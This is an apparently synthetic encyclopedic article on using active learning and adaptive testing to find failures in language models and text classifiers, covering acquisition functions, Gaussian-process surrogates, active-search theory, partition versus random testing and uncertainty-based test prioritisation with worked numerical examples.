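# Active learning for finding failures in language models during automated testing

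## How a testing loop chooses its next input

Active learning is a set of machine-learning methods in which a program picks the examples a person should label next, rather than leaving the choice to chance. Researchers developed it to train models with fewer labels. The same methods can also search for mistakes in a finished language model, such as a text classifier, which assigns each message to a category, or a large language model, which writes text in response to a prompt. In a testing loop, a tester runs the model being tested, called the target model, on some inputs, sees which outputs are wrong, and uses those results to choose the next inputs.

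The older alternatives, writing the tests in advance or drawing inputs at random, are simpler. A testing loop takes more work to set up, so it is worthwhile only if it finds more problems for the same effort.

Problems can be counted as failures or as defects. A failure is one input on which the output is wrong by the stated expectation, and a defect is the shared cause or pattern behind many failures. Suppose a parcel company uses a classifier to sort customer messages into "complaint" and "no complaint", and it returns "no complaint" for "I wouldn't call the driver helpful". That is a failure. If the classifier gets this message wrong because it misreads negated praise, the misreading is a defect, and it will probably cause errors on many other messages, such as "The packaging wasn't great". *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction between a "failure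 case" and a "failure mode". It adds that a mode reflects how the model fails rather than what the input is about, so ten wrong answers about chemistry may have ten different causes.

### Fixed test suites

A fixed test suite is a set of tests chosen before the run and left unchanged whatever the results. It is usually a labelled benchmark, a collection of inputs with correct answers that the developers kept out of the training data. Running the target model on it gives an accuracy score. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) objected that such data often has the same biases as the training data, so the score can overstate the model's performance, and that a single number doesn't show where the model fails.

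Their alternative was CheckList, a format for behavioural suites, meaning suites that look only at inputs and outputs and ignore the model's internals. A CheckList suite is a grid. Its rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation or robustness to typos, and its columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a batch of short, simple inputs with known answers.
- An invariance test changes an input in a way that should leave the answer alone, such as swapping one city for another in a tweet to an airline. The model fails if its prediction moves.
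- A directional test makes a change whose effect is known. Adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

Invariance and directional tests need no labels, because the expectation concerns the relation between two outputs.

Templates can generate many test inputs at once. In CheckList, Ribeiro and colleagues give the pattern "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", with a list of fillers for each slot. Two negations, two verbs and three nouns make twelve sentences, all of which a sentiment model should classify as negative. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 76.4% of the negation tests in their opening example. Two research models scored 91.5% and 93.9% on the benchmark sentences that contained negation, but still failed simple negation templates. Those models are now outdated, but the format is still in use, and *Test It Before You Trust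 It* (2025) adapts CheckList's perturbations to large language models.

A behavioural suite checks only what its writers thought of. Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial models on sentences like "The food is not poor", and the models failed between 19% and 54% of the time. When the negation and the praise were further apart, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", all three failed at least 98% of the time. A writer who had stopped at the simpler template would have missed the worse problem, because a fixed suite doesn't use a bad result on one template to search for similar templates.

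### The loop, step by step

A testing loop searches for failures by using earlier results to choose the next input. In ProbeLLM, Huang and colleagues write the next test as a draw from a policy, x<sub>t+1</sub> ~ π(· | H<sub>t</sub>), where H<sub>t</sub> is the history of every input tried so far and whether it passed or failed. Random sampling and fixed suites are the cases in which π ignores H<sub>t</sub>.

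1. The tester assembles a start set: some random inputs, a slice of a benchmark, or a few handwritten tests.
2. The target model processes them.
3. An oracle decides whether each output is right. The oracle may be a stored label, a rule, a person or a judging model.
4. The loop updates its picture of where the target model fails. This can be a plain list of past failures, or a surrogate model, which is a cheap model that predicts where the target model will fail or what the right label is.
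5. An acquisition function gives every candidate input a score.
6. The highest-scoring batch becomes the next set of tests, and the loop returns to step 2.
7. The loop stops when the budget runs out. The budget may be a number of tests, labels, minutes or dollars.

Suppose the parcel company has a pool of 50,000 old messages, an employee who acts as the oracle, and a budget of ten labels. (The numbers are invented.) The start set is six random messages. The classifier gets five right and fails on "I wouldn't call the driver helpful". In each later round, the surrogate gives every remaining message a predicted chance of failure, which is higher for messages that resemble known failures, and an unfamiliarity value between 0 and 1, which is higher for messages unlike anything tested so far. The acquisition function is the chance of failure plus half the unfamiliarity, and the loop tests the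 two messages with the highest totals. The table shows four candidates from each round.

| Round | Candidate | Chance of failure | Unfamiliarity | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I can't say the packaging was good." | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | failure |
| 1 | "Brilliant, three weeks and still no parcel." | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.60 | pass |
| 1 | "The driver was helpful." | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 | not run |
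| 1 | "Please change my delivery address." | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not run |
| 2 | "I would not describe the service as quick." | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.80 | failure |
| 2 | "The courier wasn't rude at all." | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.65 | pass |
| 2 | "¿Dónde está mi paquete?" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.55 | not run |
| 2 | "Please change my delivery address." | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not run |

After the first round, the surrogate predicts a higher chance of failure for negated praise and a lower chance for sarcasm. In the second round, the classifier handles a negated insult correctly, so the problem seems to be negated praise rather than negation in general. Labeling ten inputs has uncovered three failures, all caused by the same defect.

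These results would please a tester collecting examples for a repair, but one who wanted to know what else is broken might wish the loop had tried the Spanish message. If unfamiliarity had counted in full, that message would have scored 1.00 and the loop would have tried it first in the second round. Every acquisition function has to balance exploiting known weak spots against exploring unfamiliar inputs.

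### Acquisition functions in real systems

The simplest acquisition function uses no surrogate model. In *AutoNLU*, Sethi, Savenkov and colleagues (2021) worked on the language-understanding models behind Facebook's voice assistant. They scored each logged request as one minus the model's confidence in its reading of what the user wanted, and sent the highest-scoring requests for checking. They considered training a separate model to predict mistakes, but the confidence scores were already in the logs.

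The method tends to miss confident errors. If the parcel classifier is 97% sure that "I wouldn't call the driver helpful" is not a complaint, the message scores 0.03 and goes to the bottom of the list. The method is also a borderline case of a loop, because the score does not depend on the test results. The target model does not change between rounds, so the ranking doesn't either, and the tester can sort the pool once and work down it.

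Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, use a surrogate that does learn from each result. It is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every input x a predicted error score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which measures how unsure the prediction is. Their acquisition function is

α(x) = 1[μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ λ] × σ²(x).

The bracket equals 1 if the input plausibly reaches the failure threshold λ and 0 otherwise, and β sets how loose this test is. Among the inputs that pass, σ² favours those for which the surrogate's predictions are least certain. Testers can train the surrogate beforehand on other models' results on the same questions, which helps as long as the target model tends to fail where they did.

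ProbeLLM keeps its picture in a tree, where each new test descends from an earlier one. For an earlier test v with parent u, the score is

p̂(v) + β√(log N(u) / N(v)),

where p̂(v) is the share of v's descendants that failed and N counts how often the search has passed through a test. It is close kin to the parcel company's score: an estimated failure rate plus a bonus for neglected ground.

### Where the candidates come from

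In the parcel example, the candidates came from a pool, and the loop could score all of them. Sethi and colleagues did this with about one million requests from a month of production traffic. Every request in such a pool came from a real user, but ranking the requests cannot reveal a failure that the pool does not contain.

Some collections are too large to score item by item, so the loop uses past failures as queries to search them. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) describes a search that generates questions from the paragraphs of a huge knowledge base. At each step, it retrieves paragraphs similar to those that led to earlier errors, until the budget runs out. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) applies the idea to images. A person labels the retrieved images, and the next retrieval combines a text description of the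 topic with visual similarity to the failures found so far.

The remaining option is to have a language model write new tests. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, thought a text made up by a learning algorithm was "unlikely to be a legitimate natural language expression", and Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, still warned of gibberish. Large language models have removed that objection. ProEval gives its generator the pool inputs with the highest acquisition scores and prompts it for a new, harder test that shares their features. Without further guidance, the generator tends to imitate those inputs, for example by turning problems about counting apples into more problems about counting apples. ProEval therefore picks a topic separately and prompts the generator to apply the failure pattern to it. ProbeLLM switches between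 a mode that looks for topics far from those already covered and a mode that makes small changes to one test. In *AutoBencher*, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) have a language model propose and refine descriptions of whole datasets before it writes the questions and answers.

A testing loop can generate inputs that no existing collection contains. Generation is the natural choice when there is no collection, which is the situation *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) addresses. But a generated test has no trusted label, and it may be invalid or nearly identical to an earlier one.

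### What a person still does

Software can run the target model, update the surrogate, score the candidates and pick the batch. The oracle is harder to automate. Using a stored label or a rule takes almost no effort where one exists, and ProbeLLM uses only questions with checkable answers, which its generator verifies through web search and by running code. In the parcel example, only a reader can judge whether a message is a complaint. People also make labelling errors, which Sethi and colleagues found to be a "surprisingly common" cause of apparent bugs, partly because the inputs that confuse a model are often hard for annotators as well.

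People also judge whether a generated test is fair. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, a tool in which a language model proposes tests and the user accepts the valid ones. The model then uses the accepted tests to propose the next round.

People also used to sort failures into named defects themselves. ProbeLLM automates this by grouping failures according to both the question and a description of the error. A language model then summarises each group, using its typical failures and similar inputs that the target model got right. Those correct cases show where the defect stops, as "The courier wasn't rude at all" did in the parcel company example.

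### Training, finding failures and measuring accuracy

Three different aims use nearly the same loop, and a method that suits one can serve another badly.

Active learning was originally a way to train models. Lewis and Gale had a classifier label news headlines by topic, obtained the true labels of the four headlines it classified with the least certainty, retrained it and repeated the process. This method, called uncertainty sampling, cut the labelling needed by a factor of up to 500 on some tasks. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) looked at 33 recent projects with human annotators and found that uncertainty sampling was still the dominant strategy, and that 39% of the projects stopped when the budget ran out. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) breaks the training loop into five steps: initialise,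 query, annotate, train and terminate. A testing loop has no training step, because the target model stays frozen and the aim is to collect its failures.

A message that a parcel classifier barely gets right is useful for training but worthless to someone collecting failures. Lewis and Gale also described relevance sampling, a closer precursor to failure search, which labels the texts most likely to belong to the class of interest. If that class is "failure", the method becomes a testing loop that only exploits, always choosing the inputs it rates most likely to fail. Lewis and Gale thought relevance sampling was reasonable when the user mainly wants to see the relevant texts, but warned that it tends to select redundant examples, which is also a problem in failure search.

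The third aim is to measure accuracy with few labels. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) choose inputs in proportion to their expected loss, roughly how wrong the model is likely to be, and then reweight the results to correct the bias towards hard cases. They also explain why active learning methods designed for training don't suit testing. Those methods avoid inputs whose correct label is inherently noisy, because more labels there do little to improve the model, but such inputs still contribute to the error that testing has to measure. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation enough to make the approach practical for large models by using a small surrogate model that needs no updating. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) divides the pool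 of inputs by estimated difficulty before allocating expert labels among the groups.

ProEval uses the same surrogate to find failures and to measure accuracy, but a different acquisition function for each. To find failures, it uses the formula above. To measure accuracy, it picks the input that would most reduce the uncertainty of the estimated average. That choice depends on which inputs it has already tested but not on their results, so a tester can plan the whole batch in advance. A search for failures cannot be planned this way, because each choice depends on earlier results. The failure rate in such a search also does not measure the model's accuracy. In the parcel company's loop, the classifier failed three of ten tests, but its error rate on ordinary customer messages could be far lower than 30%.

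## Theory: when choosing by past failures should beat random or fixed tests

Finding as many failures as possible within a budget is an example of active search. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) defines the problem for tasks such as fraud detection and drug discovery. A finite collection contains some members of a valuable class. The searcher can ask an oracle about a fixed number of items, one at a time, and tries to find as many members as possible. In a testing loop, the collection is the pool and the valuable class is the failures. Only the number of failures found counts, so a search can succeed even if the surrogate ends up wrong about most of the pool.

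### Looking beyond the next test

Suppose a surrogate model uses the results so far to assign each untested input a probability of failure. With one test left, the best choice is the input with the highest probability. Exploring has no value at that point because no later test can use the result.

With two tests left, the item most likely to fail can be the wrong one to test first. Garnett and colleagues prove this with three items, which could be three messages to the parcel company. Two contain the same negated phrase, and the classifier will get either both right or both wrong, with a 0.3 chance of getting them wrong. The third is sarcastic, is unrelated to the other two, and has a 0.4 chance of failure.

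A greedy loop always tests the message most likely to fail, so it starts with the sarcastic message and then tries one of the pair. Its expected number of failures is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. A loop that plans both tests starts with one of the pair. If that message fails, the loop tests the other one, which is certain to fail too. If it passes, the loop tests the sarcastic message. This plan's expected number of failures is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88. In general, if the pair fails with probability ε and the single message with a higher probability δ, planning ahead adds ε(1 − δ) expected failures, which is positive unless the single message is certain to fail.

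Garnett and colleagues also proved that, however far ahead a loop plans, there are pools on which planning one test further does better by any chosen factor. The proof uses clumps of inputs that fail together. A loop that plans three tests ahead can't distinguish a clump of three from a clump of three hundred, so it chooses small clumps whenever their inputs are slightly more likely to fail. But planning further ahead takes much more computation, which grows as (2n)<sup>ℓ</sup> for a pool of n inputs and a plan of ℓ tests. For the parcel company's 50,000 messages, that is about 10<sup>10</sup> steps for two tests and 10<sup>15</sup> for three.

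*Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2018) proves that no polynomial-time method (roughly, none fast enough for large pools) can guarantee finding any fixed fraction of the targets that the optimal plan would find. The proof constructs pools in which a small hidden set of inputs encodes the location of a large group of targets, and a fast method almost never finds the hidden set. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021) extends the result to searches with a second, cheaper source of labels, as when a tester uses a judging model alongside human labels. These are worst cases, and real pools may be much easier to search, but a tester can't infer from the theory alone that a particular active learning loop will do well on a particular model.

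Jiang and colleagues also offer a practical compromise called efficient nonmyopic search, which treats all the tests after the next one as a single batch. An input's score starts with its own probability of failure. For each of the two possible results of testing it, the method adds up the highest probabilities that the surrogate would then give to the remaining inputs, one for each test left in the budget. The average of the two sums is added to the score. For the three messages, this method gives exactly the 0.88 and 0.7 calculated above. As the budget runs down, the sums have fewer terms and exploration counts for less, until the last test is purely greedy. The tester doesn't have to choose a weight for exploration, as the parcel company did when it gave unfamiliarity a weight of half.

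Running tests in batches is convenient, but no result can guide the choice of later tests until the whole batch finishes. Jiang and colleagues proved that on some pools the best one-at-a-time search beats the best batched search by a factor that grows at least as fast as b / log T, where b is the batch size and T is the budget. A fixed test suite is the extreme case, because it puts the whole budget in one batch. So a loop could have a large advantage over a fixed suite, at least on pools where each result helps show where to test next.

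### Gaussian processes and the level-set rule

These results take the failure probabilities as given, and a working loop has to get them from somewhere. One common source is a Gaussian process, which starts with a guess about every input and corrects it as results come in. Let X be the inputs tested so far and y their results, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The updated prediction and its variance are

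μ<sub>t</sub>(x) = μ(x) + k(x, X) K<sup>−1</sup> (y − μ(X))

σ<sub>t</sub>²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K<sup>−1</sup> k(X, x).

Here μ(x) is the initial guess, and k(x, x′) is the covariance between the results for two inputs, which measures how strongly they tend to vary together. K contains the covariances among the tested inputs, plus an allowance for noise. y − μ(X) is the difference between each test result and its initial guess. The formula uses these differences to adjust the guesses for untested inputs, weighted by how closely those inputs are related to the tested ones.

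After a single noise-free test, if every input has the same starting prediction μ and standard deviation s, an input's prediction becomes μ + ρ(y − μ) and its standard deviation becomes s√(1 − ρ²), where y is the test result and ρ is the input's correlation with the tested input. Suppose every message starts with a predicted score of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the first message tested is a failure, which scores 1. The prediction for a message with a correlation of 0.75 rises to 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.8, and its standard deviation falls to about 0.26. Both values stay the same for an uncorrelated message. The scores aren't strictly probabilities, because a Gaussian process treats pass and fail as points on a continuous scale and can predict values below 0 or above 1. This simplification keeps the formulas exact and quick to compute.

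A loop can choose the next test from these predictions using the acquisition function that Huang and colleagues apply in ProEval. This level-set rule selects the input whose prediction is least certain among those with μ + βσ ≥ λ. (A level set is the set of inputs whose score reaches a given threshold.) The table shows the rule applied to three candidates with λ = 0.5.

| Candidate | μ | σ | μ + βσ for β = 0 | for β = 1 | for β = 2 |
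|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

With β = 0, only A reaches the threshold, so the loop tests A. With β = 1, both A and B qualify, and the loop tests B because it has the higher variance (0.09, compared with 0.01 for A). With β = 2, all three qualify and the loop tests C, which will probably pass. Raising β therefore moves the loop from exploitation towards exploration.

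Unlike efficient nonmyopic search, the level-set rule doesn't account for how many tests are left. With β = 1, it would choose B even for the last test, when A is more likely to fail. Even with β = 0, it picks the least certain qualifying input rather than the one most likely to fail. A tester who only wants to find as many failures as possible could lower β as the budget runs down and make greedy choices at the end.

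### The clustering assumption

The arguments so far assume that failures cluster, so that one test result helps predict the results for similar inputs. If every correlation between messages were zero, the Gaussian process would never change its prediction for an untested message, and past failures would not help choose the next test.

Researchers who test ordinary software have relied on the same assumption for decades. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports that several groups independently found that a program's failing inputs tend to form contiguous regions. If so, passing inputs also form regions, and a tester should stay away from inputs that passed until one fails, then test close to the failure. The Gaussian process does both. If the first message in the example had passed, the related message would have dropped from 0.2 to 0.05, and the unrelated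 one would have become the better choice.

Adaptive random testing uses only the second strategy. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Leung and Mak, 2004) describes a version in which the tester draws ten random candidates, measures how far each is from the nearest test already run, and runs the farthest one. Suppose a program should check whether x + y is greater than 4, but a programmer has typed 3 instead. The failures then form a diagonal strip across the plane. If the point (2.2, 2.2) passes, (2.1, 2.1) is a poor next test because it is too close to (2.2, 2.2) to have much chance of landing in the strip.

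Chen and colleagues tried adaptive random testing on 12 small numerical programs with planted errors. It needed fewer tests than random testing to reach the first failure in all 12, but the reduction ranged from 1% to 52%. In the program with the largest reduction, the average fell from 1,431 tests to 686. They expected the method to help when failures form blocks or strips, but not when failures are isolated points. Choosing each new test requires calculating the distance from every candidate to every earlier test, so a run of 686 tests takes about 2.3 million distance calculations.

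Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, argued that the time spent calculating distances makes the method impractical in most situations. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with planted faults. On a simple program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. They also objected that earlier studies had used simulations or programs with unrealistically high failure rates. Lower failure rates require more tests, and the number of distance calculations grows with the square of the number of tests. If the failure rate drops from one input in a thousand to one in a million, random testing needs about a million tests to find a failure instead of about a thousand, and that increase in tests multiplies the distance calculations by a million.

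Meyer (2011), in *Testing insights*, replied that he distrusts any conclusion drawn from artificial faults. His complaint is fair, but it applies equally to the planted errors in the favourable experiments by Chen and colleagues. Later evidence on running time is mixed. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, adaptive random testing needed 21% fewer tests for a stack program but took about eleven times as long. For an event-notification system, it cut both tests and time by more than 80%.

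The objection about running time matters much less for language models. A large model can take seconds to answer and a person may need longer to judge the answer, so a few thousand distance calculations add little. A more worrying problem is that Arcuri and Briand found adaptive random testing only slightly more likely than random testing to find a failure, even with the number of tests held equal. Spreading tests out is therefore a weak strategy by itself, and most of what a loop can gain has to come after the first failure.

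Closeness is also much harder to define for text than for a pair of numbers. Loops usually compare texts by their embeddings, lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represent meaning. The survey reports that adaptive random testing tends to become less effective as the number of dimensions grows. On programs that take strings of characters as input, its results ranged from 48% worse than random testing to 462% better. Two messages can also be similar in ways unrelated to whether the model fails. "I wouldn't call the driver helpful" is almost the same string as "I would call the driver helpful", which the parcel classifier may handle correctly. A loop benefits from clustering only if its similarity measure reflects what makes the target model fail.

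### The break-even cost

Suppose failures cluster in a pool of 1,000 inputs. The target model fails on 40% of the inputs in a bad region of 100 and on 2% of the other 900, so the pool contains 40 + 18 = 58 failures. A tester can run 100 tests. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) gives formulas for the expected number of failures found. If the tester chooses inputs at random, it is nθ, where n is the number of tests and θ is the overall failure rate, or 100 × 0.058 = 5.8. If the tester divides the tests between regions, it is the sum of n<sub>i</sub>θ<sub>i</sub>, where n<sub>i</sub> is the number of tests in region i and θ<sub>i</sub> is its failure rate. With 80 tests in the bad region and 20 outside it, the sum is 80 × 0.40 + 20 × 0.02 = 32.4.

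The guided tests find about 5.6 times as many failures as random tests. If each guided test costs more than 5.6 times as much, random tests would find more failures for the same money. The advantage also depends on what the tester measures. Much of the older theory uses the chance of finding at least one failure. On this pool, 100 random tests already have a better than 99% chance of that, so guided testing can improve it by almost nothing.

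The figure of 32.4 failures depends on knowing from the start where the bad region is. Suppose instead that the loop chooses its first 30 tests at random and, optimistically, that a single failure in the region is enough to reveal it. There is a 29% chance that none of the 30 tests finds a failure there, in which case the loop continues at random. Otherwise, it runs the remaining 70 tests in the region and finds about 30 failures in total. Averaged over both cases, the expected total is about 23 failures, and the break-even cost drops from 5.6 to just under 4.

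A loop can also concentrate its tests in the wrong region. If it puts 80 tests into 100 ordinary inputs and 20 into the rest of the pool, it will find only 2.8 failures on average, about half as many as random choice would find. Most loops would shift their tests elsewhere after a run of passes, but a fixed allocation would not change.

### Partition testing against random testing

The question of when to concentrate tests is older than machine learning. In partition testing, a tester divides the inputs into groups, for instance by program feature, and tests some from each. Chen and colleagues recount that when Duran and Ntafos simulated partition and random testing in 1984, partition testing found only slightly more faults with the same number of tests. Duran and Ntafos concluded that random testing probably took less effort per fault if dividing up the inputs was a lot of work.

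Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found the result so counterintuitive that they repeated the comparison with different settings, but got much the same answer. They concluded that partition testing is more valuable when the groups are narrow, reflect expected failures, and have a good chance of containing some. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, then analysed the problem mathematically. Partition testing helps by concentrating failures in a group, as in the bad region of the pool. If the groups have low failure rates and the tester samples them too thinly, it can be many times worse than random testing.

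A tester who doesn't know where the failures are can still divide the tests so that the chance of finding at least one failure is never lower than with random choice. Weyuker and Jeng showed this for groups of equal size with an equal number of tests in each. Chen and colleagues describe a generalisation to groups of unequal size, in which each group gets tests in proportion to its size. On the 1,000-input pool, this means 10 tests in the bad region and 90 outside, which gives 4 + 1.8 = 5.8 expected failures, the same as random choice. To do better, the tester needs to know something about where the failures are and put more tests there.

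A testing loop gathers this information from its own results, but the people who write a fixed suite need it in advance. If they already suspect that a classifier misreads negated praise, they can put 80 of their 100 tests there from the start and expect the full 32.4 failures without spending any tests on exploration. In theory, a loop should therefore beat a fixed suite written by well-informed testers only when the model has weaknesses they didn't anticipate.

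### Counting defects instead of failures

The comparison changes if the tester counts defects instead of failures. Suppose all the failures in the bad region have one cause, while each of the 18 failures outside has its own. Random choice has a 98% chance of finding the defect in the bad region and finds 1.8 of the others on average, for a total of about 2.8 defects. The loop with 80 tests in the region is almost certain to find the defect there but finds only 0.4 of the others on average, for a total of 1.4. The loop therefore finds about half as many defects as random choice, even though it finds more than five times as many failures.

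The problem comes from the objective, which counts the fortieth example of a defect as much as the first. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) studies objectives that give less value to each additional find of the same class. A loop with such an objective would leave the bad region after finding a few examples. However, the hardness result still holds, and the tester needs a way to group failures by defect during the search.

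Böhme and Paul (2015) model ordinary software in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* and count each error only once, which makes their model a better guide to finding defects. They divide the possible inputs into groups. Within a group, either every input triggers the same error or none does. An ideal systematic tester tries exactly one input from each group, but takes c times as long per test as a random tester. In one of their examples, there are 1,000 groups of equal size, 15 of them contain errors, and c is 2. After 800 units of time, the systematic tester has found 6 errors and the random tester about 8. After 1,600 units, each has found 12.

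Random testing does well early because almost every input comes from a new group. Later, its inputs keep coming from groups already tested. It does worst when most groups are tiny. In a simulation with a few huge groups and many tiny ones, 10,000 random tests found fewer than 3 of 20 errors, and the systematic tester could take about 100 times as long per test and still be as efficient as random testing.

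Böhme and Paul also proved that, when the goal is to cover a given share x of all possible inputs, systematic testing is less efficient than random testing if each systematic test takes more than about 1/(ex − ex²) times as long as a random one, where e ≈ 2.718. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the goal is to cover 90% of inputs, a systematic test must take less than about 41 milliseconds. In their simulations, the real limit was often much lower than this bound.

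Their systematic tester never tests the same group twice, which no real testing loop can manage, but unlike such a loop it picks the next group at random and learns nothing from its failures. The model also assumes that an input always gives the same result, whereas a large language model may answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time. So the exact limits don't carry over, but Böhme and Paul's practical suggestion probably does. They suggest starting with random tests and switching to the slower systematic method when the expected wait for a random test to find something new exceeds c. In the example with equal groups and c = 2, that point comes after the random tester has visited half of them.

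For a language model, c depends mostly on the oracle. Suppose an employee needs 30 seconds to label a message and the loop adds 2 seconds of computation per test. Then c is 32/30, or about 1.07, far below every break-even point for the 1,000-input pool. If the messages already have labels and a small classifier processes each one in 10 milliseconds, the same 2 seconds make c about 200. The tester could run the whole pool in ten seconds and find all 58 failures, while the loop would need more than three minutes for its 100 tests.

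## Experiments that rank labelled data by the model's own uncertainty

The easiest way to check a method of choosing tests is to try it on a dataset that already has labels. Researchers hide the labels and rank the inputs by a score that should be high where the target model is likely to fail. They then reveal the labels from the top of the list down and record how soon the failures appear. The experiment needs no new labels, so researchers can repeat it on hundreds of models.

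In most of these experiments, the score comes from the target model's output, as in Sethi and colleagues' work on Facebook's voice assistant. A ranking fixed in advance isn't updated as failures are found, but it takes very little compute, so a loop that learns from failures should have to beat it as well as random choice.

### Measuring how early the failures appear

The usual measure is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. For n inputs of which m are failures, at ranks r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>m</sub>, it is

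APFD = 1 − (r<sub>1</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>) / (nm) + 1 / (2n).

If a list of ten inputs has failures at ranks 1 and 3, the APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. Failures at ranks 1 and 2 would give 0.90, the best possible score for two failures in ten inputs, and failures at ranks 9 and 10 would give 0.10. Random order averages 0.50. One minus the APFD is roughly how far down the list the average failure is, so an APFD of 0.85 means the average failure is about 15% of the way down.

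APFD has two drawbacks for a tester with a small budget. It averages over the whole list, but the tester will only see the top. These experiments also count every misclassified input as a separate fault, so APFD measures failures rather than defects.

### Four scores from the output probabilities

A classifier gives each class a probability and returns the class with the highest one. Four common uncertainty scores use only these probabilities. In the table, p<sub>1</sub> is the highest probability, p<sub>2</sub> is the second highest, and the sums run over all classes. The last three columns apply the formulas to a two-class classifier.

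| Score | Formula | p<sub>1</sub> = 0.55 | p<sub>1</sub> = 0.80 | p<sub>1</sub> = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 1 − p<sub>1</sub> | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Margin | 1 − (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Entropy | −Σ p<sub>c</sub> ln p<sub>c</sub> | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| DeepGini | 1 − Σ p<sub>c</sub>² | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

*DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) proposed the last of these for image classifiers. This score equals the chance that two labels drawn at random from the model's output probabilities differ. Computing any of the four requires running the target model on the whole pool, but Feng and colleagues argued that this takes almost no effort compared with labelling the pool by hand.

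With two classes, all four scores produce the same ranking. If the top class has probability p, the other has 1 − p. Least confidence is then 1 − p, margin is 2(1 − p), and DeepGini is 2p(1 − p). These three scores and entropy all fall as p rises from 0.5 to 1.

With three or more classes, the rankings can differ. Suppose the parcel classifier also had a class for questions, and gave one message the probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 and another 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. Margin would rank the first message higher because its top two classes are almost tied. The other three scores would rank the second higher because its probability is more spread out.

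### Scores from inside the model

Other scores need access to the model's internals. Dropout sampling runs the model many times on the same input with a different random set of neurons switched off each time. The results can be scored by the variation ratio, the share of runs that disagree with the most common prediction. If 130 of 200 runs give that prediction, the ratio is 0.35.

Surprise adequacy measures how unusual an input looks to the model. It compares the activations (the output values of the neurons in a chosen layer) with those that the training data produced. The distance-based version is

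DSA = distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class / distance to the nearest training example of any other class.

An input at distances 3 and 2 scores 1.5, so it ranks above an input at distances 1 and 4, which scores 0.25. The likelihood-based version estimates the density of training activations around the input and takes the negative logarithm of that density. A faster variant uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the input is from the average training activation, adjusted for how much the activations vary in each direction.

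Neuron coverage adapts an idea from ordinary software testing, where testers try to run every line of code. The simplest version counts a neuron as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold, and puts the inputs that cover the most neurons first. Another version counts activations outside the range seen in training.

Feng and colleagues pointed out that some of these criteria can't rank single inputs. Top-k coverage counts the k most active neurons in each layer, so every input covers k neurons per layer and they all tie. A tester can instead choose each input for the neurons it adds to those already covered. But about 1% of the inputs are enough to reach the maximum top-k coverage, and after that the method can't rank the rest.

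### The replication on film reviews

Feng and colleagues reported that DeepGini beat neuron coverage and surprise-based methods. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) repeated the comparison with new code and 39 methods. Three of its four case studies used images: handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs. The fourth used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. Weiss and Tonella trained 100 models for each case study because chance in training can change how well a method appears to work.

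They also built a second, harder test set for each task by adding corrupted inputs to the original ones. For the film reviews, they imitated bad autocompletion by swapping a word for another with the same first three letters. They also imitated faulty autocorrection, replaced words with ill-fitting synonyms and added single-letter typos. The table gives the APFD for the film reviews.

| Method | Original reviews | With corrupted reviews added |
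|---|---|---|
| Least confidence, margin, entropy, DeepGini | 73.5% | 68.9% |
| Surprise, distance-based | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| Surprise, Mahalanobis | 65.8% | 64.1% |
| Dropout sampling, 200 runs | 60.4% | 56.6% |
| Surprise, likelihood-based | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| Neuron coverage, best in their table | 60.1% | 54.0% |
| Neuron coverage, worst in their table | 26.5% | 30.8% |
| Random order | 50% | 50% |

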